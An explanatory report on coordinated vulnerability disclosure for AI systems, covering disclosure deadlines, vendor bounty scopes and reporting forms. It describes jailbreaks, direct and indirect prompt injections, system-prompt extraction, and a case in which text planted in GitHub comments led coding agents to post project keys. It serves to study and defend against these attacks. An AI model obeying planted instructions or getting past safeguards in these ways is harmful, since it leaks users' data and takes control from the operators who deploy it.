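# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI systems: reporting flaws, protecting researchers, and reports from minors

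## How vulnerability disclosure works and how AI systems are attacked

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at a time agreed with them or when a known deadline passes. The practice developed around ordinary software such as browsers and operating systems. Companies and researchers now also apply it to AI systems, mainly chatbots and the "agents" that carry out tasks for a user, but it suits these systems less well.

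In an AI system, a flaw is any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of the system's safety, security or other policies. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security property, for instance by reading data or taking actions without permission. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. A finder is anyone who discovers a flaw, whatever their age, training or motive. The vendor is the organisation that makes or maintains the product.

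### One ordinary flaw, from discovery to publication

In a hypothetical case, a woman who restores old photographs notices that a popular photo viewer crashes whenever she opens a certain damaged file. She investigates and works out that a file built the same way could make the viewer run an attacker's program on the computer of anyone who opens it. In vulnerability disclosure, a person who discovers a flaw like this is called a finder.

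Vulnerability disclosure follows a fairly settled process. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, divides it into discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Before reporting a flaw, the finder has to decide whether to do anything at all. CERT/CC accepts that there are decent reasons not to, such as when the finder is busy or the vendor has already retired the product.

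The restorer decides to report the flaw. If the vendor runs a vulnerability disclosure programme, she will find a published address and a set of rules, often with some promise about legal action, but no payment. A bug bounty programme pays for valid reports. Many vendors have neither. In CERT/CC's experience, the unprepared vendors tend to be small, new, or experienced in another kind of engineering and only recently connecting their products to the internet, and many react badly to their first report.

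If nobody answers, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a third party that passes reports between finders and affected organisations. In 2026 the US government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for vulnerabilities that AI tools find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute provides.

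The vendor triages the report by checking whether it is valid, whether it is in scope, and how urgent it is. An engineer opens the file and sees the viewer crash, which confirms within a minute that the report is valid. Developers then write a fix privately. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to set up a private place to develop the patch, a list of people who may hear of the flaw early, and a contact who can assign a CVE identifier.

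That identifier is a public catalogue number, such as CVE-2020-27930. With it, a vendor's notice, a news story and a hospital's scanning tool can all identify the same vulnerability. Google (2015) thought it important to include the number in the first public mention of a vulnerability, and promised to have one ready for any vulnerability that passed its deadline.

Once the fix is finished, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* lets the vendor decide how much to say, where to say it and whether to draw extra attention to it. The restorer may publish her own, more technical account. CERT/CC treats deployment as a separate phase because people remain exposed until they install the update.

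Two international standards cover the vendor's side of vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, with guidance on receiving reports and publishing information about fixes (ISO, 2018). ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and now lists it for revision. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of processing and fixing vulnerabilities (IEC, 2019), and CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from it. Both standards give little direction to the people who find vulnerabilities.

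### Silence, full publication and the deadline

The restorer could also have told nobody. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, the usual defence of silence is the hope that attackers will not find a flaw nobody mentions. Vendors also like silence because it spares them bad press. It is hard to establish whether silence works, since undisclosed flaws are hidden by definition.

In full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything about a flaw at once, perhaps with working attack code and without warning the vendor. Defenders of full disclosure argue that users have a right to know what they are running and can take precautions immediately, and that publicity makes vendors hurry. Publication also lets other researchers check the claim. The argument against it is that attackers read the same post before a fix exists.

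Coordinated disclosure aims to give the vendor time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, while limiting how long the vendor can delay. For years this was commonly called "responsible disclosure". Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) objected that the name made anyone who published early look improper, while some vendors used it to justify delaying fixes, sometimes for years. It proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely deployed software. TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?* recounts that Microsoft proposed the term "coordinated" the same year.

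After the name changed, people still disagreed about who should set the disclosure date. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, took "coordinated" to mean that the vendor always sets it. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers had worked on those terms for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore adopted a fixed limit of 90 days, and in February 2015 Google extended the limit to the rest of the company. There was no technical reason for the number. Google called it middle-of-the-road, since CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities, 120.

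Microsoft objected to Google's disclosure deadline. In Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Microsoft's security chief argued that every vulnerability is different, that the time needed to test a patch is unpredictable, and that publishing the details of an attack puts millions of customers at greater risk. Google partly relented by adding a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a patch scheduled.

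Google Project Zero's record suggests that vendors can usually meet its 90-day disclosure deadline. By July 2025 it had counted 1,927 vulnerabilities since it introduced a 14-day grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the other 60 became public without a patch. These are Google's own figures, and they measure how quickly vendors fixed flaws, not whether fewer people were attacked.

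Google's Project Zero tightened its disclosure rule in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team will publish a vulnerability's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Previously, a vendor that met the deadline had another 30 days for its patch to spread before the details were published. The reasons for the change all concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models help attackers find vulnerabilities faster and make it more likely that two parties will find the same one. They also shorten the time needed to turn a patch into an attack, so withholding the details for a month protects hardly anyone. Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products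 where it once found a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over individually.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced something similar within days. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI had instead left timelines open by default in its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), reasoning that harder bugs may need longer collaboration.

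Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors warned Project Zero against a sudden change. They said it would expose unfixed bugs to attackers and push Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people, and that some vendors might stop trying. The phased schedule addresses some of these concerns but does less for the volunteers who maintain free software. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

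These policies mostly cover bugs that an AI model, or a person using one, has found in ordinary software, rather than flaws in AI systems. Anthropic's 30-day period applies to reports it sends to others and does not generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, so someone who finds a flaw in Claude cannot use that policy to determine a publication date.

### What an AI system is made of

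A chatbot has several parts, often from different companies, though it looks like a single thing to the person typing into it.

- The model is a very large statistical program, trained on text, that composes a reply piece by piece. One company trains it and many others may rent it.
- Hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, come from the company that builds the product. They go to the model ahead of the conversation and tell it, for example, to be polite and to discuss only furniture.
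- Safeguards are partly habits of refusal that the developer has trained into the model, and partly separate filters that inspect what goes in or comes out.
- Documents are whatever the product gives the model to read: web pages, uploaded files, a user's email.
- Tools and accounts turn a chatbot into an agent. With them it can search, run code, send messages or change files. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* notes that such systems may carry out whole sequences of actions with less human involvement.

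An AI product is still software, with login pages and databases, and it can have any of the vulnerabilities that ordinary software has. It also has a new weakness, because hidden instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and no hard boundary inside the model separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but training only makes a model more likely to do so. The photo viewer's flaw also let data act as instructions, but an engineer could find and replace the faulty lines of code.

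### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Security people use "safeguard bypass" for any technique that gets round an AI system's protections. Two kinds matter most, and writers often confuse them.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, suppose a developer trains its model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, but a reader presents the request as part of an elaborate game and the model names the murderer. The user wrote the input and wanted the output, so nobody has deceived the user or compromised anyone's data. The harm in this example is trivial, but a user could use more dangerous output to harm third parties. The developer is mainly responsible for the fix because it trained the model to refuse, although a company renting the model can add its own filter.

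In a prompt injection, untrusted text makes a model act against its instructions. The injection is direct when the user types that text. Suppose a furniture shop has told its assistant to talk only about furniture. A customer enters a message disguised as a note from the shop's management, and the assistant writes limericks about football for the rest of the conversation. No safeguard forbids limericks, but the shop has lost control of its own assistant. This harms the shop through embarrassment, a larger bill, or something worse if the assistant can approve refunds. The shop can fix much of this itself by removing the assistant's ability to approve refunds, but the developer is responsible for making the model follow its instructions more reliably.

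A prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads. Suppose a man asks his email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one newsletter contains a line asking any AI that reads it to end with a cake recipe. He gets his summary, followed by a recipe for lemon cake. He did nothing unusual, and the newsletter's writer never had access to his account. If the assistant can also send mail, a similar line could make it forward a private message to a stranger. The flaw is then a vulnerability in the strict sense, and the user is its victim. He can do little except withdraw the assistant's permissions, but the maker of the email product can do more, such as requiring his approval before the assistant sends anything.

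The same text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, and vendors differ on which of these they accept as security reports.

### Where the ordinary process strains

Some files crash a program every time they are opened, but a jailbreak may work once and then fail on the next attempt, because most AI products choose each piece of a reply partly at random. Suppose a technique succeeds one time in twenty and the attempts are independent. A triager who tries it five times has a 77 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95 to the fifth power), and could then close the report as invalid in good faith. The triager would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker with a script can quickly make a hundred attempts, which gives a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

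A useful report on such a flaw therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, and says exactly what the finder tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the channel the finder used to reach it and the finder's location, yet most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

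The photo viewer had one vendor, but a flaw in AI may not belong to any one company. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal" flaws that can affect many AI systems at once. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody owns gradient descent, its inventors could not fix the products that use it, and it is hard to tell from outside which products those are. A flaw in a single developer's model can also reach widely, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, raises the question of what disclosure window makes sense when a universal jailbreak affects every customer who rents the model.

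Repair is the hardest part. Ordinary patches can fail too, and Google Project Zero recalls several that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability, but the photo viewer at least has a definite piece of code to correct. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model further or adding a filter, but either may block the reported wording and still let a paraphrase through. If the repair cuts the success rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand, someone who makes a handful of attempts is much less likely to succeed, but a script that makes a thousand still has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the flaw counts as fixed is then a matter of judgement, and so is the publication date under any policy that ties publication to the fix.

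A fixed date such as Google Project Zero's new one avoids that argument but revives the older worry about publishing unfixed flaws. For ordinary software, Project Zero has pointed out that its reports usually describe only one vulnerability in a chain, so an attacker still has a lot of skilled work to do. This reasoning applies poorly to a jailbreak, because the published text may be the whole attack, and an attacker may only need to paste it into a chat window.

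## Which AI flaws count as reportable

AI companies turn away many reports of real failures, usually by listing the kind of flaw as out of scope. The programme will not reward reports of such flaws and may not assess them at all.

The weakness that makes the email assistant obey a line in a newsletter is both a flaw and a vulnerability, and the line itself is a safeguard bypass. An incident occurs only when the assistant sends someone's private message to a stranger. People can report one of these without knowing about the others. A researcher who tests the assistant on two of her own accounts can find the vulnerability without causing an incident. A man who learns that a stranger has his private message can report the incident even if he doesn't know what caused it.

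A safeguard bypass is a technique, a flaw is a condition, and an incident is an event. Company rules often blur these distinctions by excluding "jailbreaks" or "prompt injections" by name, regardless of what the technique achieves. Terms also differ between specialties. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second.

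### Broken security or broken policy

On the narrow view, a flaw is reportable only if it breaks a security property. The CVE programme, which the non-profit MITRE manages, looks for harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads data they should not, changes it, or knocks the service out. The method of attack does not matter. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) illustrates this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text entered into a website runs as a database command. If customers' data leaks, the company has a vulnerability whether the attacker typed a database command or a prompt to a language model.

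This test is fairly easy to apply, and it requires no more of AI makers than of other toolmakers. Piao and colleagues compare AI makers to the makers of spell checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their product from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that counting only security vulnerabilities misses much of what goes wrong with models. In their hypothetical example, a maker says its model is free of demographic bias and an independent auditor agrees, but somebody then finds bias against a group the auditor never examined. There is no vulnerability, because nobody has stolen data or crashed anything, but the people affected need to know, the maker should have a chance to correct the model, and the auditor should test more widely next time. They therefore define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour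 outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design.

People expect a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so a broad definition of a flaw needs a way to distinguish flaws from ordinary mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed messages may only require updating the training data. A simple procedure for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting, because routine retraining may not stop it. Some outputs are so bad that the developer would not accept them even once. Most failures fall between these extremes, and people have to judge them case by case. A reporter can make an ordinary error rate look like a serious flaw, and a vendor can dismiss a real fault by saying the system is working within its normal parameters.

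Cattell and colleagues propose that each developer publish an extended model card describing the model's intended uses and limits. Triagers would compare reports with the card, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Because the developer writes the card, it could reduce what counts as a flaw by promising little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by including common uses that the developer did not foresee. If a general chatbot became popular for medical questions, its maker could not dismiss a medical failure just because the card never mentioned medicine. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of an implicit policy as flaws. This makes it harder for developers to avoid reports by writing vague policies, but someone then has to decide what the implicit policy was.

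*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a central, neutral body to track safety hazards the way the CVE programme tracks vulnerabilities. Whoever found a problem would first analyse it with the model's provider. If it proved to be a safety hazard, the body would give it a unique public number.

The security field has also been inconsistent in how it catalogues model failures. According to Cattell and colleagues, one of the two machine-learning entries that MITRE recognised in 2024 concerned a Proofpoint email-security product. Attackers could exploit it by building a copycat of its model, which required a large number of example messages and their scores. By contrast, CERT published a note about a vulnerability that researchers found in Cylance's malware detector, but the vulnerability received no CVE identifier.

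Some of this disagreement arises because "reportable" covers several decisions. A company can read a report without paying for it, and it can pay for a report that never gets a CVE identifier. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the security forms at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC accepted only vulnerabilities, while three public incident databases accepted vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents of every kind. Their own form also accepts all of these. It sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and checks separately for illegal imagery. They argue that accepting all reports misses fewer genuine problems, though it takes more questions to sort them.

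The broad view seems right for deciding which reports to accept. Finders often cannot tell which category their discovery belongs to, and a company learns nothing from reports it discourages people from sending. The broad view works less well for deciding which reports to pay for, because a company that offers money for any policy breach will receive many trivial reports.

### What 264 vendors accept

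Piao and colleagues examined what companies publish about which AI flaws are reportable. They took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged the duplicates, which left 264 vendors. They excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files (a standard way for a website to publish its security contact), on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some with only a contact address and a few lines of text.

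The researchers divided each document into standard parts, such as scope and rules of engagement, and coded the passages about AI by theme. Two authors independently coded the same 100 of the 422 passages. They agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One author then coded the rest.

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36 per cent) had no public reporting channel, and 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than the rest, as 48 per cent mentioned AI and 8 per cent lacked a channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68 per cent lacked a channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach and attack than a chatbot on the open internet.

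They sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) explain to some degree how they handle AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give definitions or guidance. Another 29 add AI products or attack names to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel without a reward.
- Silent vendors (115) have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
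- Restrictive vendors (103) either have no channel, which is true of 96 of them, or expressly refuse AI reports, which is true of seven.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for a group made up almost entirely of companies that have published nothing. A young company without a security contact may not have thought about it. Companies may also fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has a policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities, but it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

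The researchers also counted how often policies put each kind of issue in or out of scope. The counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which differ slightly between passages.

| Issue named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
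| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (a false answer presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and come from written policies, so they don't measure how triagers treat real reports. Still, vendors consistently accept issues that their policies define by a broken security property, such as access to another customer's data, but disagree on those defined by a technique or a kind of content.

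The study also offers some support for the broad view. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of these entries, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerability reports. The database depends heavily on the press and public submissions, which are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a data leak that the company quietly fixed, so it cannot show the true share of each kind of harm. It does show that the public often complains about failures that most disclosure programmes do not accept.

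### The reasons for turning reports away

In the study by Piao and colleagues, the most common reason for excluding AI issues was too little demonstrable impact, which eight vendors cited. This is fair when a user has coaxed a chatbot into swearing, but as a general rule it assumes the narrow view, because a safety failure can do serious harm without exposing anyone's data. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a related reason, that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. But a jailbreak may also endanger people outside the session, for instance if a model helps somebody plan an attack.

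Seven vendors said that the supposed attack was expected behaviour. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy contains a reasonable example of this defence. Its programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched on the mode responsible. The defence is weaker if the vendor never told anyone what to expect. A language model can produce almost any text, so "expected" should refer to something the vendor wrote down before the report arrived.

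Four vendors regarded the risk as low. GitHub, for example, described a trade-off between security and usability. Vendors have to make such trade-offs, but the right balance changes as the product does. A prompt injection that could only spoil a summary becomes much more serious once the assistant can send mail. If the technique is on a fixed list of exclusions, the company may never hear that the risk has grown.

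Two vendors said that they could not patch the flaws. OpenAI says on its security bounty page that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It still asks people to report them through a feedback form, so the difficulty of repair is a reason to send these reports to another team rather than refuse them. Vendors can also reduce harm without correcting the model. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google accepts that abuse risks are often part of a useful feature and calls for protections against exploitation at scale instead of removing the feature.

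Google has two further objections to rewarding jailbreaks. There may be infinitely many for any model, and it is hard to decide whether two are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets the reward. These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak separately, but they are not reasons to refuse reports of jailbreaks, which Google itself says have real, negative effects.

Google's earlier criteria (2023) also excluded harmful answers already available online. Online availability is a sensible test for a single answer, but it is little help in judging the technique that produced it, which may also work on questions whose answers are much harder to find.

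Five vendors excluded failures that they could not reproduce consistently. Such failures are hard to triage, and OpenAI has since quantified the problem.

### What four companies accept now

OpenAI has two public bounties. Its security bounty excludes the content of prompts and responses unless it also has a security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. Its safety bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts some abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers outsiders hijacking a user's agent, agents taking disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways round account suspensions and similar controls. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme is meant to find flaws that could lead to material harm in products such as the Atlas browser and the Codex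 coding agent.

OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and can be fixed with a discrete, practical step. A flaw that creates such a path but has no such fix does not clearly qualify, although users may have more reason to worry about it.

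In October 2025 Google moved AI issues from its abuse programme to a dedicated AI programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. That exclusion cannot cover every prompt injection, because OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, and one is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The other summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

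The two accounts are compatible if Google rejects prompt injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that harm a victim. This reading fits the rest of the scope SecurityWeek describes, which includes changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback tools in its products.

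Anthropic's general bug bounty covers infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which people must apply to join, rewards universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak reliably gets forbidden answers across a wide range of prompts. The program does not cover jailbreaks that work for only one question or concern other dangers. Participants all work from the same set of harmful questions, and Anthropic grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. So a company can measure a jailbreak's impact, despite Google's doubts, at least when it defines the danger narrowly and writes the test in advance.

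Microsoft is harder to compare because it sets the scope in separate terms for each product. Under its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, Microsoft decides eligibility at its sole discretion. A finder who disagrees can ask for one re-review within 30 days, but Microsoft carries it out and its decision is final, whereas Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel. Microsoft also asks for steps to reproduce the problem on a fresh install. That suits a program on a laptop better than a model on a company's servers, where the finder may not be able to see which version is running. However, Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor they followed.

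### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

Under OpenAI's safety bounty, an outsider's prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if it is reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed with a much lower rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who sends 20 emails, each with a 5 per cent chance of success (a tenth of OpenAI's threshold), therefore has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once.

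The attempts may not be independent. The same text might always work on accounts with certain settings and never on others, so sending it to one person 20 times would be no more effective than sending it once. But this offers little protection if the attacker writes to many people. The expected number of successes is *n* times *p* either way, so emailing 10,000 people who use the agent would hijack it for 500 of them on average.

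There is still a good practical case for the rule. Google says that when its staff cannot reproduce a reported failure, they may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the failure may happen about once in every hundred attempts. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1 per cent of the time, the triager needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

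Engineers face the same problem when they check a repair. Five failed attempts are good evidence that they have weakened an attack that used to work half the time, but if the attack worked only 5 per cent of the time, five failures in a row are likely even if the repair did nothing. Finders can also understand what the company wants more easily from a published figure than from a word like "consistently".

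The figure is imprecise because the announcement does not say how many attempts a triager should make. If the test were ten attempts with at least five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent would fail it about 38 per cent of the time. The rule may also encourage finders to keep improving an attack until it qualifies, which delays the report and leaves them with a more dangerous attack.

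A bigger problem is that the threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a flaw can cause. An injection that sends a user's mailbox to an attacker one time in twenty is much worse than one that adds an irrelevant recipe to every summary. It would make more sense to consider the success rate together with the severity of the result and the number of people an attacker could reach. OpenAI could still require a 50 per cent success rate for its standard reward without discouraging reports of rarer failures.

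### Four cases

Suppose a customer persuades the furniture shop's assistant to print its hidden instructions. If the shop meant to keep them private, this is a flaw, but whether it is also a vulnerability depends on what they contain. Google's earlier criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, covered such a leak only if it exposed sensitive information. A supplier's password would qualify, but an instruction to be polite and discuss only furniture would not. If a password leaks, the shop should change it and keep the new one out of the instructions, since the model may reveal them again.

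An email that makes an assistant send private data to an attacker is a reportable vulnerability on either view. Google lists a nearly identical attack among its qualifying examples, and OpenAI accepts it if it works at least half the time. Anthropic's wording is less clear, because the attack works through the model's responses, which are out of scope, but results in unauthorised access to data. The finder would do well to begin the report with the result, that a stranger can read the user's mail, and then explain the prompt injection.

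When a user jailbreaks a model to get dangerous advice in their own session, that is a flaw because the model has breached its safety policy, but no security property has failed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their open bounties. The finder can still report it through Google's feedback tools or Anthropic's email address, and a universal jailbreak that yields detailed information about biological threats may qualify for Anthropic's separate scheme.

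In the other version, an ordinary user asks about a medicine and the model recommends a dangerous dose. Nobody has bypassed a safeguard, and the user is the person at risk. The narrow view excludes this, as it does the jailbreak. On the broad view, there is a strong argument for reporting it, especially if the model gives other people the same advice. It is an incident if someone follows the advice and is harmed.

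False answers are the hardest flaws to report usefully. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening date for a museum, the mistake is probably part of the expected error rate, and using the product's feedback button is enough. But if a company sells an assistant for checking train times and it gets every Sunday service wrong, that behaviour contradicts the product's stated purpose, and anyone can test it by comparing its answers for several Sundays with the timetable. This is a flaw under the definition that Cattell and colleagues propose, although most vendors would still not treat it as a security report.

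## How a report is coordinated when the flaw is shared or cannot be fully fixed

After a company accepts a report, it still has to verify the report, warn anyone else affected, fix the flaw and publish. Those steps suit a flaw with one owner and a definite fix. Between October 2025 and April 2026, three companies dealt with an AI flaw that had no single owner and no definite fix.

### Comment and Control

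Aonan Guan, a security engineer, was studying AI agents that work inside GitHub, the website where many programmers keep and discuss their code. GitHub can start an automated job whenever someone proposes a change to a project or reports a problem with it, and some projects now give these jobs to an agent. The agent reads what the outsider wrote and may also run commands on a machine that holds the project's keys, the password-like strings that give access to its code and paid services.

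Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes how an outsider could put instructions in that text to make the agent collect the keys and post them on GitHub, where the outsider could read them. This is an indirect prompt injection, but in two of the three products the job started automatically, without the victim asking the agent for anything. By default, GitHub withholds keys from jobs triggered by changes in an outsider's copy of a project, but some projects override this default.

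Guan first reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. It affected Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

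Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the technique on Google's Gemini CLI Action and on Copilot Agent, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report, calling the flaw a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan reverse-engineered the product's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

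| Product | Bounty | Vendor's position | Known change by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | A known limitation of the architecture | None announced; GitHub was exploring further restrictions |

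Guan published his post in mid-April 2026. Lyons reported that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or issued a public advisory, and that none answered her questions. Guan told her he knew of users who had set their projects to keep running a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, those users may never learn that they need to switch versions. In his post, Guan documents demonstrations and does not claim that anyone had stolen real keys this way.

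Nine days later Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI, but it concerned a related flaw and credited researchers at two other firms. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) explains that the tool automatically trusted settings files in the folders it worked on, and that one of its modes ignored the user's list of permitted commands. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the matching CVE identifier to 24 June and describes only the settings-file problem. Enforcing the list of permitted commands should also make Guan's attack harder, but users would not learn of his findings from either notice.

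Google's advisory contains the information that Guan's users lacked. In it, Google lists the affected and fixed versions, tells users who have pinned their projects to an old version to upgrade, and warns that some automated jobs may then stop working. So Google was able to write an ordinary advisory for a flaw that partly involved prompt injection.

### Receiving and checking the report

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) at the address its bounty rules give for problems with models. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026). Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for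 their developers.

They also tried the thumbs-down button in Google's product. Google sent no acknowledgement, and the form let them complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it, which is what the developer needs for a universal jailbreak. Both accounts come from finders with grievances, and one ignored email does not establish how xAI treats reports in general. Still, a company can list an address in its policy without having anyone ready to act on the reports it receives.

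Other recipients ask for too much or too little information. Longpre and colleagues found 53 fields on MITRE's form and seven on OpenAI's bounty form. Of the 12 systems they compared, only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and nine allowed public disclosure. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

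FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, opens with three yes-or-no questions, about past harm, possible malicious use, and real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even as evidence. The rest of the form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, so a finder in a hurry can send a short report, though the developer may have to ask for more detail.

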